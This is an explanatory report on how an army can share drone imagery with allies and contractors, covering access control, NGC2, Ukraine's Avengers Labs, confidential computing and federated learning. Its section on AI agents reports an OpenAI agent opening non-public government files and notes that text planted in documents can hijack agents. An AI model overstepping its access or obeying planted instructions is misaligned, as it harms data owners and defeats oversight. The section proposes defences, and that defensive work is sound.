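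| An ally wants images to train its own detector | Years | Recognition of the army's own vehicles | Share images of enemy vehicles only | After a year, unless both sides renew |
| An analyst wants the radio intercept behind a report | As long as the source works | The chance to judge the evidence directly | Refuse the intercept and send a reliability rating | Not applicable |

The decision in the ally's row to withhold data on the army's vehicles has a drawback. A detector trained without that data may mistake those vehicles for the enemy's, so the officer might share the data for a joint operation.

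### When sharing is worth the risk

If 20 recipients each hold a full copy of the images, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 18 per cent. A second theft of the same images adds little harm, so the expected yearly loss is about 18 per cent of the harm done if the images reach the enemy. As a rough test, sharing full copies is worthwhile only if the yearly gain is greater than that expected loss.

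Judging all 20 recipients together can hide some who aren't worth the risk. Suppose sharing with all 20 gains 25 points, but 15 of the recipients account for 24 of those points. Sharing with everyone leaves a net gain of 25 − 18.2, or about 7 points. Sharing with only the 15 lowers the chance of a breach to 14 per cent and leaves 24 − 14, or 10 points. Each extra recipient adds between 0.8 and 1 percentage point to the risk, so each should bring a gain of about one point to be worth including.

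In practice, some recipients are less careful than others. If one of the 20 has a 10 per cent chance of a breach and the others still have a 1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one breach rises from 18 to about 26 per cent.

Breaches are not independent either. Someone who takes over one officer's email account can use it to deceive the other 19 recipients, so one breach makes the next more likely. If instead the only way in were a flaw in software that all 20 shared, with a 1 per cent chance that someone exploits it in a given year, a thief would get every copy or none, and the chance of a breach would be 1 per cent rather than 18. That is better for an army whose recipients all hold the same images. But if an army has divided its data among 20 units, the flaw could expose all of it at once and undo the benefit of dividing it.

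People also dispute G and L. Those who want the data usually estimate the gain, while those who guard it usually estimate the loss. After WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports in July 2010, Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking US officer, said those responsible might already have blood on their hands. When the diplomatic cables came out that November, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, called the consequences for US foreign policy "fairly modest". Although the two men were speaking of different documents, their remarks show how far apart well-informed estimates can be.

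The test can still help the army compare options. Suppose that sharing the full images gains 20 points, and that a version without locations keeps 16 of them but would do only 30 per cent as much harm if it leaked. If L is 100, full sharing leaves about 2 points and the reduced version about 10.5. The reduced version beats full sharing whenever L is above about 31, and is worth sharing until L reaches about 290. Two officers who put the loss at 50 and 250 would disagree about sharing the full images, but both should agree to share the version without locations.

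## Controlling who can read and change the data

The officer in the invented army has agreed to share images of enemy vehicles with an ally for a year. She can't approve every file herself, so the army needs software that applies her decision to each request, including those made with a stolen password.

### Checking every request

Older military networks mostly check users when they log in. After that, a user can move from server to server with few further checks, and so can an intruder who has taken over the user's account. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for data and trusts no user or device merely for being inside the network. As the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) explains, defenders who use this design assume that an enemy is already inside. They verify each user, device and program,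 reduce a user's access if the user behaves strangely, and log each transaction.

Zero trust requires a decision on each request, and the Pentagon wants to make those decisions with attribute-based access control, which compares facts about the user, the device and the situation with labels on the data. An older method gives each role, such as "analyst", a fixed list of folders. Roles are easy to understand, but the invented army might need 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 of them to separate 20 sectors, three nationalities and two clearance levels. With attributes, one rule can cover every combination.

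### One request from an allied analyst

An analyst in an allied force might ask for drone images from the army's northern sector because her country's detector works poorly in snow.

First, before anyone asks for an image, the army labels it with its classification, the countries that may see it, the sector, the unit that owns it and whether it shows any of the army's own vehicles.

When she logs in, the system identifies her by a smart card and a PIN, and her laptop by a digital certificate stored on it. It also checks that the laptop has the latest security updates. The army has no personnel file on her, so it relies on her own government to vouch for her clearance and her job.

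The system then compares these facts with the rule. It lets her read an image only if all of these are true:

- Her clearance is at least as high as the image's classification.
- Her country is on the image's release list.
- The image comes from a sector that her task covers.
- The image shows none of the army's own vehicles.
- Her laptop is registered and up to date.
- The year agreed with her country has not run out.

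Suppose 60,000 of the million images come from the northern sector. Of these, 5,000 show the army's own vehicles and another 3,000 have no release list, so the system lets her see the other 52,000. It grants only the access her task needs, so she can view the images on the army's server for the next eight hours. Copying them to her own country's servers requires a separate request, which has its own rule. If her laptop misses an urgent update at noon, her next request fails, even though her morning requests succeeded.

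Finally, the system logs her account, the laptop, the time, each image she opened and each request it refused. The log is useful only if a person or program reads it. If she normally opens 400 images a day and her account opens 52,000 in one night, the army should suspend the account and phone her. The log also has to be stored on a separate server where the people it records can't delete entries.

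### Permission to read and permission to write

An attacker can steal images with read access alone and poison a data set with write access alone. The best-known early rules for computers holding secret data dealt only with theft. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, proposed that users should not read data above their clearance or write secrets into a less secret file. Their rules would still let someone with a low clearance add material to a Secret file he can't read, which is enough to poison a data set. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later proposed a matching rule for integrity, under which a less trusted source may not change more trusted data.

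The invented army can apply both ideas by giving each kind of user separate permissions.

| User | May read | May add | May change or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone unit | Its own images | New images | Nothing |
| Labeller | The assigned batch | Labels for that batch | Own labels, until the batch is submitted |
| Allied analyst | Enemy vehicles in the northern sector | Proposed corrections | Nothing |
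| Data set editor | The whole set | Nothing | Labels, if a second editor approves |
| Training server | The frozen version | New models, in a separate store | Nothing |

If an analyst notices 300 images of snow-covered launchers labelled as lorries, she can report them but can't relabel them. Two editors check each report. The second editor takes 50 minutes to check all 300 images at ten seconds each.

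Requiring two editors for each label change causes delay but adds a lot of protection. Suppose there are five editors, and an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of taking over each one's account in a given year. If any editor can change labels alone, the chance that an intruder can do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If every change needs two editors, the intruder must take over at least two accounts, and the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. The benefit is smaller if one malicious email can fool several editors.

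Release lists need even tighter control than vehicle labels, because anyone who can add a country to an image's list can give that country, including their own, permission to read the image.

### Labels that work across NATO

The analyst's request is easy to decide only if her country's computers and the army's use the same label format. The NATO standard STANAG 4774 sets a format for confidentiality labels, which give the security policy they follow, the classification and any further limits, such as the countries that may receive the data. A second NATO standard, STANAG 4778, sets out ways of attaching the label to the data. The label can go inside the file, in a wrapper around it or in a separate record that points to it. A digital signature can cover the label and the file together, so that a computer will detect if someone changes "Secret" to "Unclassified".

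Labels in a common format can still be wrong. Countries must still agree which of their classifications are equivalent, and an army that wants to decide access requests by sector or vehicle type has to agree on labels for those too. Ordinary editing can also separate an image from its label, for example when an analyst takes a screenshot. There appears to be no public audit of how consistently NATO members apply the two standards.

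### The US Army's new command system

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, NGC2, shows what can happen when an army connects its data before it can control who has access. The system is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, describes the system's four layers: the applications that soldiers use, the data, the computers that store it, and the radios and satellite links that carry it. In 2025 the weapons company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

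On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, warned in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what," he wrote. Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, a Reuters story, that Chiulli found any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need. The system also kept no log of what users did. It would have checked the allied analyst's identity, but would not have compared her request with a rule or recorded it. A thief with one stolen password could have reached everything, and investigators could not have established afterwards what the thief had read.

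Chiulli also objected that the system hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. The higher counts are not necessarily worse, because some weaknesses flagged by code scans turn out to be harmless. Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

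Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That is consistent with Chiulli's count of flaws, which concerned other companies' applications, but it doesn't address his complaint that users could see everything. In a statement reported by BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. He told Stone on 3 October that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that developers had fixed many problems within days or weeks.

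Garciga's remarks to Reuters were about flaws in applications, which programmers can often patch quickly. Labelling an army's data and writing rules for it takes much longer. At the Army association's annual meeting that October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, was still asking "How do we get attribute-based access control?", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He also asked how the Army should tag its data.

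Meanwhile, two divisions tested competing versions, one led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer for both (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Anduril leads the work with its Lattice software, Palantir supplies its Foundry system, and Raft, a smaller company, provides registries of the available data, along with tools for converting it. Lockheed is now helping to install Anduril's data layer in the division it had been equipping, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). The Army made the choice under a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion.

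A common layer makes access easier to control because the Army can write a rule once and apply it everywhere, but a mistake in the rule then applies everywhere too.

In late July about 10,000 soldiers tried the system in a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin. By then it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 companies. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that monitoring tools had recently detected unusual behaviour in one application during testing and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army's cyber command has also assessed the system's defences during tests over the past year.

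Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system when their connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days there, adds that some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed and that equipment overheated, so soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

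An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. After commanders complained, the developers redesigned it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. This also improves security, because a crew that can't log in easily will leave a tablet unlocked or share one account.

Outsiders can verify only some of this. Two news organisations saw the memo, and reporters watched soldiers use the system. But the account of the quarantined application comes from one officer, and Axios doesn't report whether an intruder had compromised it. The tools that caught it monitor how software behaves, so the episode doesn't show that the system records which files each person opens. GAO audited the programme's schedule and cost, not its access controls, but it cites an Army test report from early 2026.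 The report called the system's communications resilient, although the test had not pushed them to their limit, and left a review of vulnerabilities to later events.

The most convincing public evidence would come from a test in which independent testers log in with accounts whose rights they know, try to open files outside those rights, and publish how many attempts the system refused and how many it logged. The Army doesn't appear to have published such a test. It plans to have the system throughout I Corps, its Pacific-focused corps, by the end of 2027, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps* (2026). In November 2026 an officer of the division that tested the system said its shared data layer was "accessible from all Echelons" (Osborn, 2026, *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*). That could mean that every level of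 command can see all the data, or that users at each level can see only what they have permission to see.

### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

The Pentagon requires every part of the department to complete 91 zero trust activities by 30 September 2027 to reach what it calls the target level. SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* reports that another 61, for an advanced level, are due by fiscal 2032.

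By February 2025 the department had completed 14 per cent of the target-level activities across its 58 components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). There doesn't seem to be a more recent public figure for the whole department. In September 2025 the official in charge told Defense One (2025) that the components would need all of the roughly 24 months left.

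In April 2025 the DoD Inspector General found gaps in the planning. The department had written the strategy and principles that Congress required, but had not finished its policies for weapon systems, infrastructure and industrial equipment. The auditors also examined plans from 11 of the 45 components and found that four fell short. Some officials explained that they first had to find out what equipment they owned.

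Two later audits looked at the department's large business systems, which handle work such as pay and supply. In June 2025, GAO (2025) found that 4 of 24 programmes had no plan to adopt zero trust by the deadline. In September 2026, with a year to go, 6 of 18 had no plan, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs*. The audits covered different numbers of programmes, so the figures don't prove that planning has got worse. Neither audit covered battlefield systems.

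The Pentagon is also still working on the second step of the analyst's request, identifying the user. In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA calls this the "critical first layer" of zero trust. A month later a senior Pentagon technology official said that the department and the armed services still ran several separate identity systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*. If one system lists a sergeant's new job and another still lists his old one, the same access rule may produce different results for him. ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust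 at Scale* reports that the Coast Guard, which has the same deadline, is behind schedule and must move 300 applications to modern identity management.

Completing all 91 activities would not prove that the data are safe. A US civilian cybersecurity official similarly said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) that federal agencies must now show that their zero-trust tools reduce risk, not merely that they have installed them. People also have to know how to run the tools. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, said that giving a command a complex zero-trust system without training its staff and expecting it to work "is a dream", according to Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*. Reports of a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform, emerged in December. Experts told Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores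 risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, that the breach showed that the demands of zero trust keep changing, so an organisation never finishes the work.

### When labels and accounts are wrong

Attribute-based access control applies labels even when they are wrong. If one per cent of the million images have the wrong release list, and half of those errors are too generous, the system will show 5,000 images to countries that shouldn't have them, and its log will record each one as authorised. The owner can find such errors by checking a sample of the images each ally has opened. Missing labels are easier to spot, because the system can refuse access to unlabelled images and count them. If the count keeps rising, the army needs more people labelling, or software that suggests labels for a person to confirm.

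Data is over-classified more often than under-classified because nobody is likely to be blamed for being too strict, just as nobody is likely to be blamed for refusing a request. The clearest sign of over-classification is a high rate of successful appeals. If users challenge 200 refusals in a month and the data owners reverse 150, the labels are too strict. A sudden drop in requests can be a worse sign, because users may have given up and started sending each other screenshots.

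Four members of a crew may share one login because signing in and out takes too long. If someone then leaks a file, the army can't tell from the access log which of the four opened it. The army can detect likely sharing by looking for accounts that are active 24 hours a day or in two places at once. But discipline alone is unlikely to stop the sharing if the login is as awkward as the one on the early NGC2 tablets.

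### Units that lose the connection

A unit at the front may lose contact with the server that approves requests. The army has to decide beforehand what the unit's devices will do if that happens, and each choice has a different weakness.

| Choice | How it works | Main weakness | Sign of failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached permissions | The device keeps the last approved permissions for a set time | A thief, or a user who has just lost access, can keep reading until they expire | Devices reconnect with activity from after the army withdrew access | The local map and nearby targets |
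| Emergency override | The user gives a reason and gets limited access; someone reviews it later | Users come to treat it as the normal way in | One unit uses it every day | A rare, urgent need that nobody foresaw |
| Refusal | The device opens nothing until it reconnects | Soldiers lose data when they need it most | Paper maps and voice calls replace the system | Bulk training images and secret sources |

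Cached permissions need an expiry time. Suppose a unit loses its connection 20 times a month. Seventeen of the breaks last less than an hour, two last several hours and one lasts two days. Permissions that last 12 hours cover 19 of the 20 breaks. Extending them to 48 hours covers the last one too, but gives an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet and keeps it offline up to four times as long to read it. A 12-hour limit with an override for the long break would be sensible for this unit. The army should also limit what each tablet stores, because cached permissions and overrides can only expose data that is on the device.

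US Air Force rules require any part of a system that fails a check to shut down or isolate itself instead of falling back to an unsecured mode, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office*. This is reasonable for an office network or a server that stores training images, but it would be hard to defend for a crew under fire whose tablet can't confirm its permission to show a minefield.

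Stanton has proposed letting commanders accept more risk than the rest of the force. A corps commander may share data more freely within his own area, but data leaving that area for SIPRNet, the wider Secret-level network, must pass security checks. Harper quotes Stanton as saying, "I am not going to allow a corps commander's dirty data" onto the network. The invented army can apply a similar check to units that have been offline. Their devices store new markers and corrections locally, and the server checks the user's permission again before adding them to the shared data. If the army withdrew someone's access while the unit was offline, that person's changes wait for a reviewer.

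### AI agents as users

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching for files, opening them and running commands. Since April 2026, the US Army's cyber command has been building agents to work on its networks, and people still check everything the agents do, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command is now deciding which tasks to let agents do alone.

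In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The incident shows why the system holding the files must enforce an agent's limits instead of relying on the instructions given to the agent. Stanton told Harper that the defences against an AI system breaking in are the same whether or not anyone intended the break-in.

An agent therefore needs its own account. If it borrows the allied analyst's login, the log will show her opening thousands of images that she never saw. The system should also let the agent open only what both it and the person it is working for may see. Otherwise, an agent that may read every sector because it works for many people could summarise the southern sector for the analyst, who may see only the northern one.

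Broad permissions are more dangerous for an AI agent than for a human analyst because the agent works faster. An analyst opens about 400 images a day, while an agent might go through a collection of 52,000 in minutes. If the agent's task is to find launchers in one valley, the army can give it access to only the 2,000 images from that valley, for one hour. An agent may also mistake text inside a document for an instruction, so an enemy could plant such text. An agent that reads outside material should therefore not be able to send files out of the network or change the training set.

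The army can start by letting agents only propose changes to data, not make them. If an agent suggests 1,000 label corrections a day, a person who spends ten seconds on each can review them in a little under three hours. If it suggested 20,000 a day, the army would have to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or accept some changes unchecked. The log should record who gave the agent its task, which version of the agent ran, and every file it opened or tried to change. If the agent starts opening files unrelated to its task, the army can shut down its account at once without locking out the person who assigned the task.

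## Letting outside developers train without handing over the data

The officer in the invented army has also agreed that a contractor may train a better detector on the million drone images, without the unit names or locations. She still has to decide where the training happens. The army could send the contractor a copy of the images, or keep them in a closed enclave and run the contractor's code there. With federated learning, each of the 20 units would train the model on its own images and send in only the changes to the model. The army could also give the contractor synthetic data, such as artificial images of launchers and lorries, and keep all the real images.

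| Arrangement | What the contractor sees | What can still leak | What an attacker can still poison | Cost in accuracy and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Every image and label | Everything, for as long as a copy exists | The copy and the training | None at first, but the copy goes out of date |
| Enclave | Test scores and the finished model | Images hidden in the model or the scores | The model, through the contractor's code | Slower debugging, and nobody outside can spot bad labels |
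| Federated learning | The shared model, and perhaps each unit's changes | Images that someone reconstructs from the changes | The model, through a single unit | Many rounds of training, and weaker results if the units' images differ |
| Synthetic data | Artificial images | Real images that the generator reproduces | The generator, and through it every image | Quick, but often less accurate on real video |

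### Sending a copy

If the contractor has a copy of the data, its engineers can look at the images, correct labels and start a new training run whenever they like. An engineer known as Walrus, who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than that of the model. Engineers who can see the images are more likely to notice bad labels.

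Walrus also warned that footage can reveal where an army operates and what tactics it uses. A contract can require the contractor to delete the images afterwards, but the army can't confirm that every backup is gone.

The copy also loses value as the enemy adapts. Models that recognise targets need constant updates from the field, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, gives the example of Russian tanks with added cages and improvised armour, which a model trained on older images may not recognise. The army would have to keep sending new images, and each delivery would expose more recent data to theft.

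Similar footage may already be on sale. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, offered more than half a million hours of labelled drone video from Ukraine to approved users in Ukraine, the United States and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, would not identify the source, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). It is unclear whether customers receive a copy. Customers can't trace the footage's provenance if they don't know who filmed it, and Ukraine's own controls don't protect footage sold by others.

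### Ukraine's two training platforms

In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised allies a system for training their software on Ukrainian combat data. He called the data one of his country's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*.

The same month, Ukraine opened Brave1 Dataroom, an enclave for its own companies. It runs on Palantir's software and began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones, so that companies could develop interceptor drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Developers must pass a security check before getting access. By June more than 100 companies had done so, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The enclave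 lets Ukraine avoid handing out more than 100 copies of the data that someone could steal, but a single successful attack on it could expose the data or stop everyone's training.

On 12 March the cabinet launched an experimental project to let partners train drone models on battlefield data, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). The Ministry of Defence now calls the platform Avengers Labs. The team behind Delta built it, and most of its images come from Delta, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

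A company first chooses what its model should recognise. The platform offers categories such as tanks in winter or lorries at night, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which summarises a New York Times report. The ministry gives each company only the data that suits its task, because a company that wants to intercept Shaheds needs thousands of pictures of them from different angles but doesn't need pictures of trenches.

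The company then submits its code for training and testing the model. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that training takes place on the platform and that developers can't copy or extract the data. They learn how often the model raises a false alarm or misses a target. When the results are good enough, the model leaves the enclave and can go straight into the fire-control computer of a drone or ground robot. A soldier selects the category "tanks" from the weapon's menu and launches the drone, which searches for a tank by itself.

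A company can join only if it has no owners or managers with ties to Russia, does no business there, is not under sanctions, and does not operate in occupied territory. A cabinet resolution lists all the criteria. Those the ministry has highlighted would exclude a Russian front company, but they reveal little about how well an applicant protects its passwords or whether it employs a dishonest engineer.

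Britain became the first foreign partner. On 24 August Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an agreement that will open Avengers Labs to British companies. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, the first pilot projects involve three startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project uses Ukrainian data to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders around a base. Another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. Neither project will show much about how well the images train a vehicle detector. In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions.

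The terms for companies followed on 25 September. Britain's defence ministry will choose up to 12 companies by competition, and their proposals must satisfy both countries' ministries, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Each company must also pass Ukraine's export controls before it gets access. The first competition seeks models for drones that have lost satellite navigation or have a poor link to their operators. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had given allies training data before, but never access to the platform itself. Denmark has also signed an access agreement, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*.

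Ukraine charges companies nothing for access, but they must give its armed forces a license to any software they develop with the data. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on Avengers Labs, and the ministry says three of the resulting products are in use at the front.

### What outsiders can confirm

Almost all public information about Avengers Labs comes from the two governments or from companies that use it, and even the size of its collection is uncertain. The ministry reports 5 million annotated frames, while UNIAN and Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) both cite the New York Times for more than 5 million videos. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would be about 56 hours of footage, far less than 5 million videos would contain. The ministry's figure is safer to use, since the ministry runs the platform and has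 no obvious reason to understate its holdings.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The ministry hasn't explained how it counted missed targets when it calculated its detector's 70 per cent detection rate. The head of one company reported less than 5 per cent false alarms, but that was during training, so it doesn't show how the model performs in battle. The figure is also ambiguous. If it means that the model raises an alarm on 5 per cent of empty frames, and one frame in 1,000 shows a tank, there will be about 50 false alarms for every tank. If it means that 5 per cent of all alarms are false, the model is far better.

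Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the New York Times that data from the war in Ukraine may be less useful in a conflict with different weapons and vehicles, Slovo i Dilo reports.

UNITED24 Media reports that the platform follows guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, and that major firms audit it every year. Nobody appears to have published an audit or the results of an independent attempt to extract images from the platform. The ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release, but hasn't announced how long the delay is. A ridge or road junction in the background of an image could still reveal where a drone flew.

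The enclave protects only the images inside it. Most of them come from Delta, so an intruder in Delta could steal the originals without accessing Avengers Labs.

Ukraine also has much less control over a finished model than over the images. The licences contain no separate terms on human rights, according to Slovo i Dilo, and Ukraine considers partner governments responsible for obeying the Geneva Conventions.

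Depending on one supplier is another risk, mainly for Brave1 Dataroom. If Palantir raised its prices or withdrew, Ukraine would have to move the images, labels and access rules for more than 100 companies to another system. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) describes the March project as a shift from giving one vendor access to giving many companies access. Avengers Labs should therefore reduce Ukraine's dependence on Palantir, but it runs on cloud servers abroad and so depends on their operators.

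Palantir's head, Alex Karp, has also invested in a fund that Fedorov, now a former minister, set up to bring fully autonomous weapons to the battlefield next year. UNIAN calls Karp the main investor, while Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* lists him as one of the investors. Neither report suggests that the investment affected anyone's access to data. A ministry should still know about such ties when it chooses suppliers or decides which companies to admit.

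The hypothetical army can limit its dependence by storing images and labels in a format that other software can read, holding the encryption keys itself and practising a move to another system. Its contractor will in turn depend on the army, because without a copy of the data it can't update its detector if the army closes the enclave.

### Protecting data from whoever runs the server

Ordinary encryption protects an image on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the image before training a model on it. Someone who controls the server may then be able to read the image from memory. Intel and AMD sell processors that reduce this risk by encrypting a program's memory and decrypting it only inside the chip, which engineers call confidential computing. Nvidia offers related protection for the graphics chips that do most AI training.

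The chip also signs a hash of the program it has loaded. The army checks that this matches the hash of the code it approved before sending the key that decrypts the images. This check, called attestation, is meant to let the army rent a company's server without trusting the company's staff.

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail that weakens that promise. Using a device that cost under $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from protected programs on Intel and AMD machines, including in some cases the keys for attestation. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't design this protection to withstand physical attacks. It is a smaller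 worry for a server in the army's own locked building than for one in a rented data centre.

Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls an AMD server's host software interfere with a program running in the protected environment. AMD has issued fixes, so the army should also refuse to send its key to any server without the latest ones.

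Attestation shows which code is running but not whether the code is trustworthy. If the army approves a program that hides images in its results, the program will pass attestation every time. Press reports describe Avengers Labs as encrypted, but Ukraine doesn't appear to have announced whether it uses confidential computing.

### Training at 20 sites

Federated learning suits data that an army can't or won't gather in one place, such as images from two allies whose laws forbid them to pool their footage. In the invented army, it would work like this:

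1. A central server sends the current model to all 20 units.
2. Each unit trains the model for a short time on its own images.
3. Each unit sends back how much every parameter has changed, and keeps its images.
4. The server averages the changes and adds the result to the model.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the units repeat the process until its accuracy stops improving.

If unit k has n_k images and sends the change Δ_k, the server calculates:

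new parameters = old parameters + Σ (n_k × Δ_k) / Σ n_k

Units with more images therefore have more influence. If each of the 20 has 50,000, the formula gives a simple average.

Keeping the images in place doesn't necessarily save much traffic. A detector with 50 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 200 megabytes. Over 100 training rounds, each unit would receive and send a total of 40 gigabytes. Sending its 50,000 images, at one megabyte each, would take 50 gigabytes. The saving is much larger for a unit that would otherwise send hundreds of hours of video.

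The changes can also reveal images. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han of MIT reconstructed training images from the changes those images would cause in a model. They used only a few small images at a time, so reconstruction from a long training run on 50,000 drone images would be harder, but the army should still treat the changes as sensitive.

The Swedish company Scaleout sells software for this kind of training. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, describes in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* how a site would use it. The software picks out the frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. The site then retrains and tests the model. The new version can run beside the old one until an operator approves it.

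If a site loses its connection, training can continue with the sites the server can still reach. But the units that drop out are likely to be those closest to the fighting, so the model may learn mostly from quieter sectors.

Scaleout has worked with the Swedish Air Force, but neither appears to have published results. Hellander mentions a public demonstration with the weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors, in which software analysed sensor data on an onboard computer at −18°C with no connection. This tested running a finished model, not training one across several sites. To measure how much federated learning reduces accuracy, an army could train two models on images it is free to pool, one centrally and one by federated learning, and compare them.

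### When one unit sends a false change

An intruder who takes over one unit's computer can send the server any numbers. Suppose that for one parameter, 19 units send a change of +1 and the intruder sends −99. If the server takes the mean, the result is (19 × 1 − 99) / 20 = −4, so a single unit has pushed the parameter in the wrong direction. If the server takes the median, or middle value, the result is still +1.

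The median fails once the intruder controls enough units. With nine sending −99, it is still +1, but with ten it falls to −49. An intruder with fewer units can do slower damage by avoiding extreme numbers. Suppose 15 honest units send changes from 0.3 to 1.7 in steps of 0.1, which have a median of 1.0, and five compromised units all send 0.2. None of the five stands out, yet the median of all 20 falls to 0.75. Repeated over many rounds, this bias could noticeably change the model.

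The median can also discard what an honest unit has learned. Suppose only one of the 20 units operates in a snowy forest, and one parameter matters only for launchers under snow. The snow unit sends +10 for that parameter and the others send 0. The mean is 0.5, so the model improves a little each round. The median is 0, so the model never learns about snow from that unit, however many rounds the army runs.

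A compromise is to limit the size of each change before averaging. With a limit of 5 in either direction, the intruder's −99 counts as −5 and the mean is +0.7. The snow unit's +10 counts as +5, which leaves a mean of +0.25. The intruder still does some harm and the model learns more slowly from the snow unit, but both problems are smaller than before.

The army can also test an unusual change before accepting it. If the snow unit's change helps the detector find launchers in trusted images of snowy forests without making it worse on other images, the army should keep it. The test works only if the army has such images, and it may still miss a backdoor.

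These defences conflict with one way of keeping the changes private, in which the units encrypt them so that the server can read only the total. The encryption makes it much harder to reconstruct any one unit's images, but it also prevents the server from taking a median or testing one unit's change separately. The invented army might reasonably let the server read each change because its own staff run the server. Two allies who don't trust each other's staff might prefer the encryption and accept more risk of poisoning.

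### Artificial images

Synthetic images come from a simulation or an image-generating model. A simulation can show a launcher from every angle and in any weather, and it can label each image automatically because it records where it placed the vehicle. This is most useful for vehicles that drones have rarely filmed.

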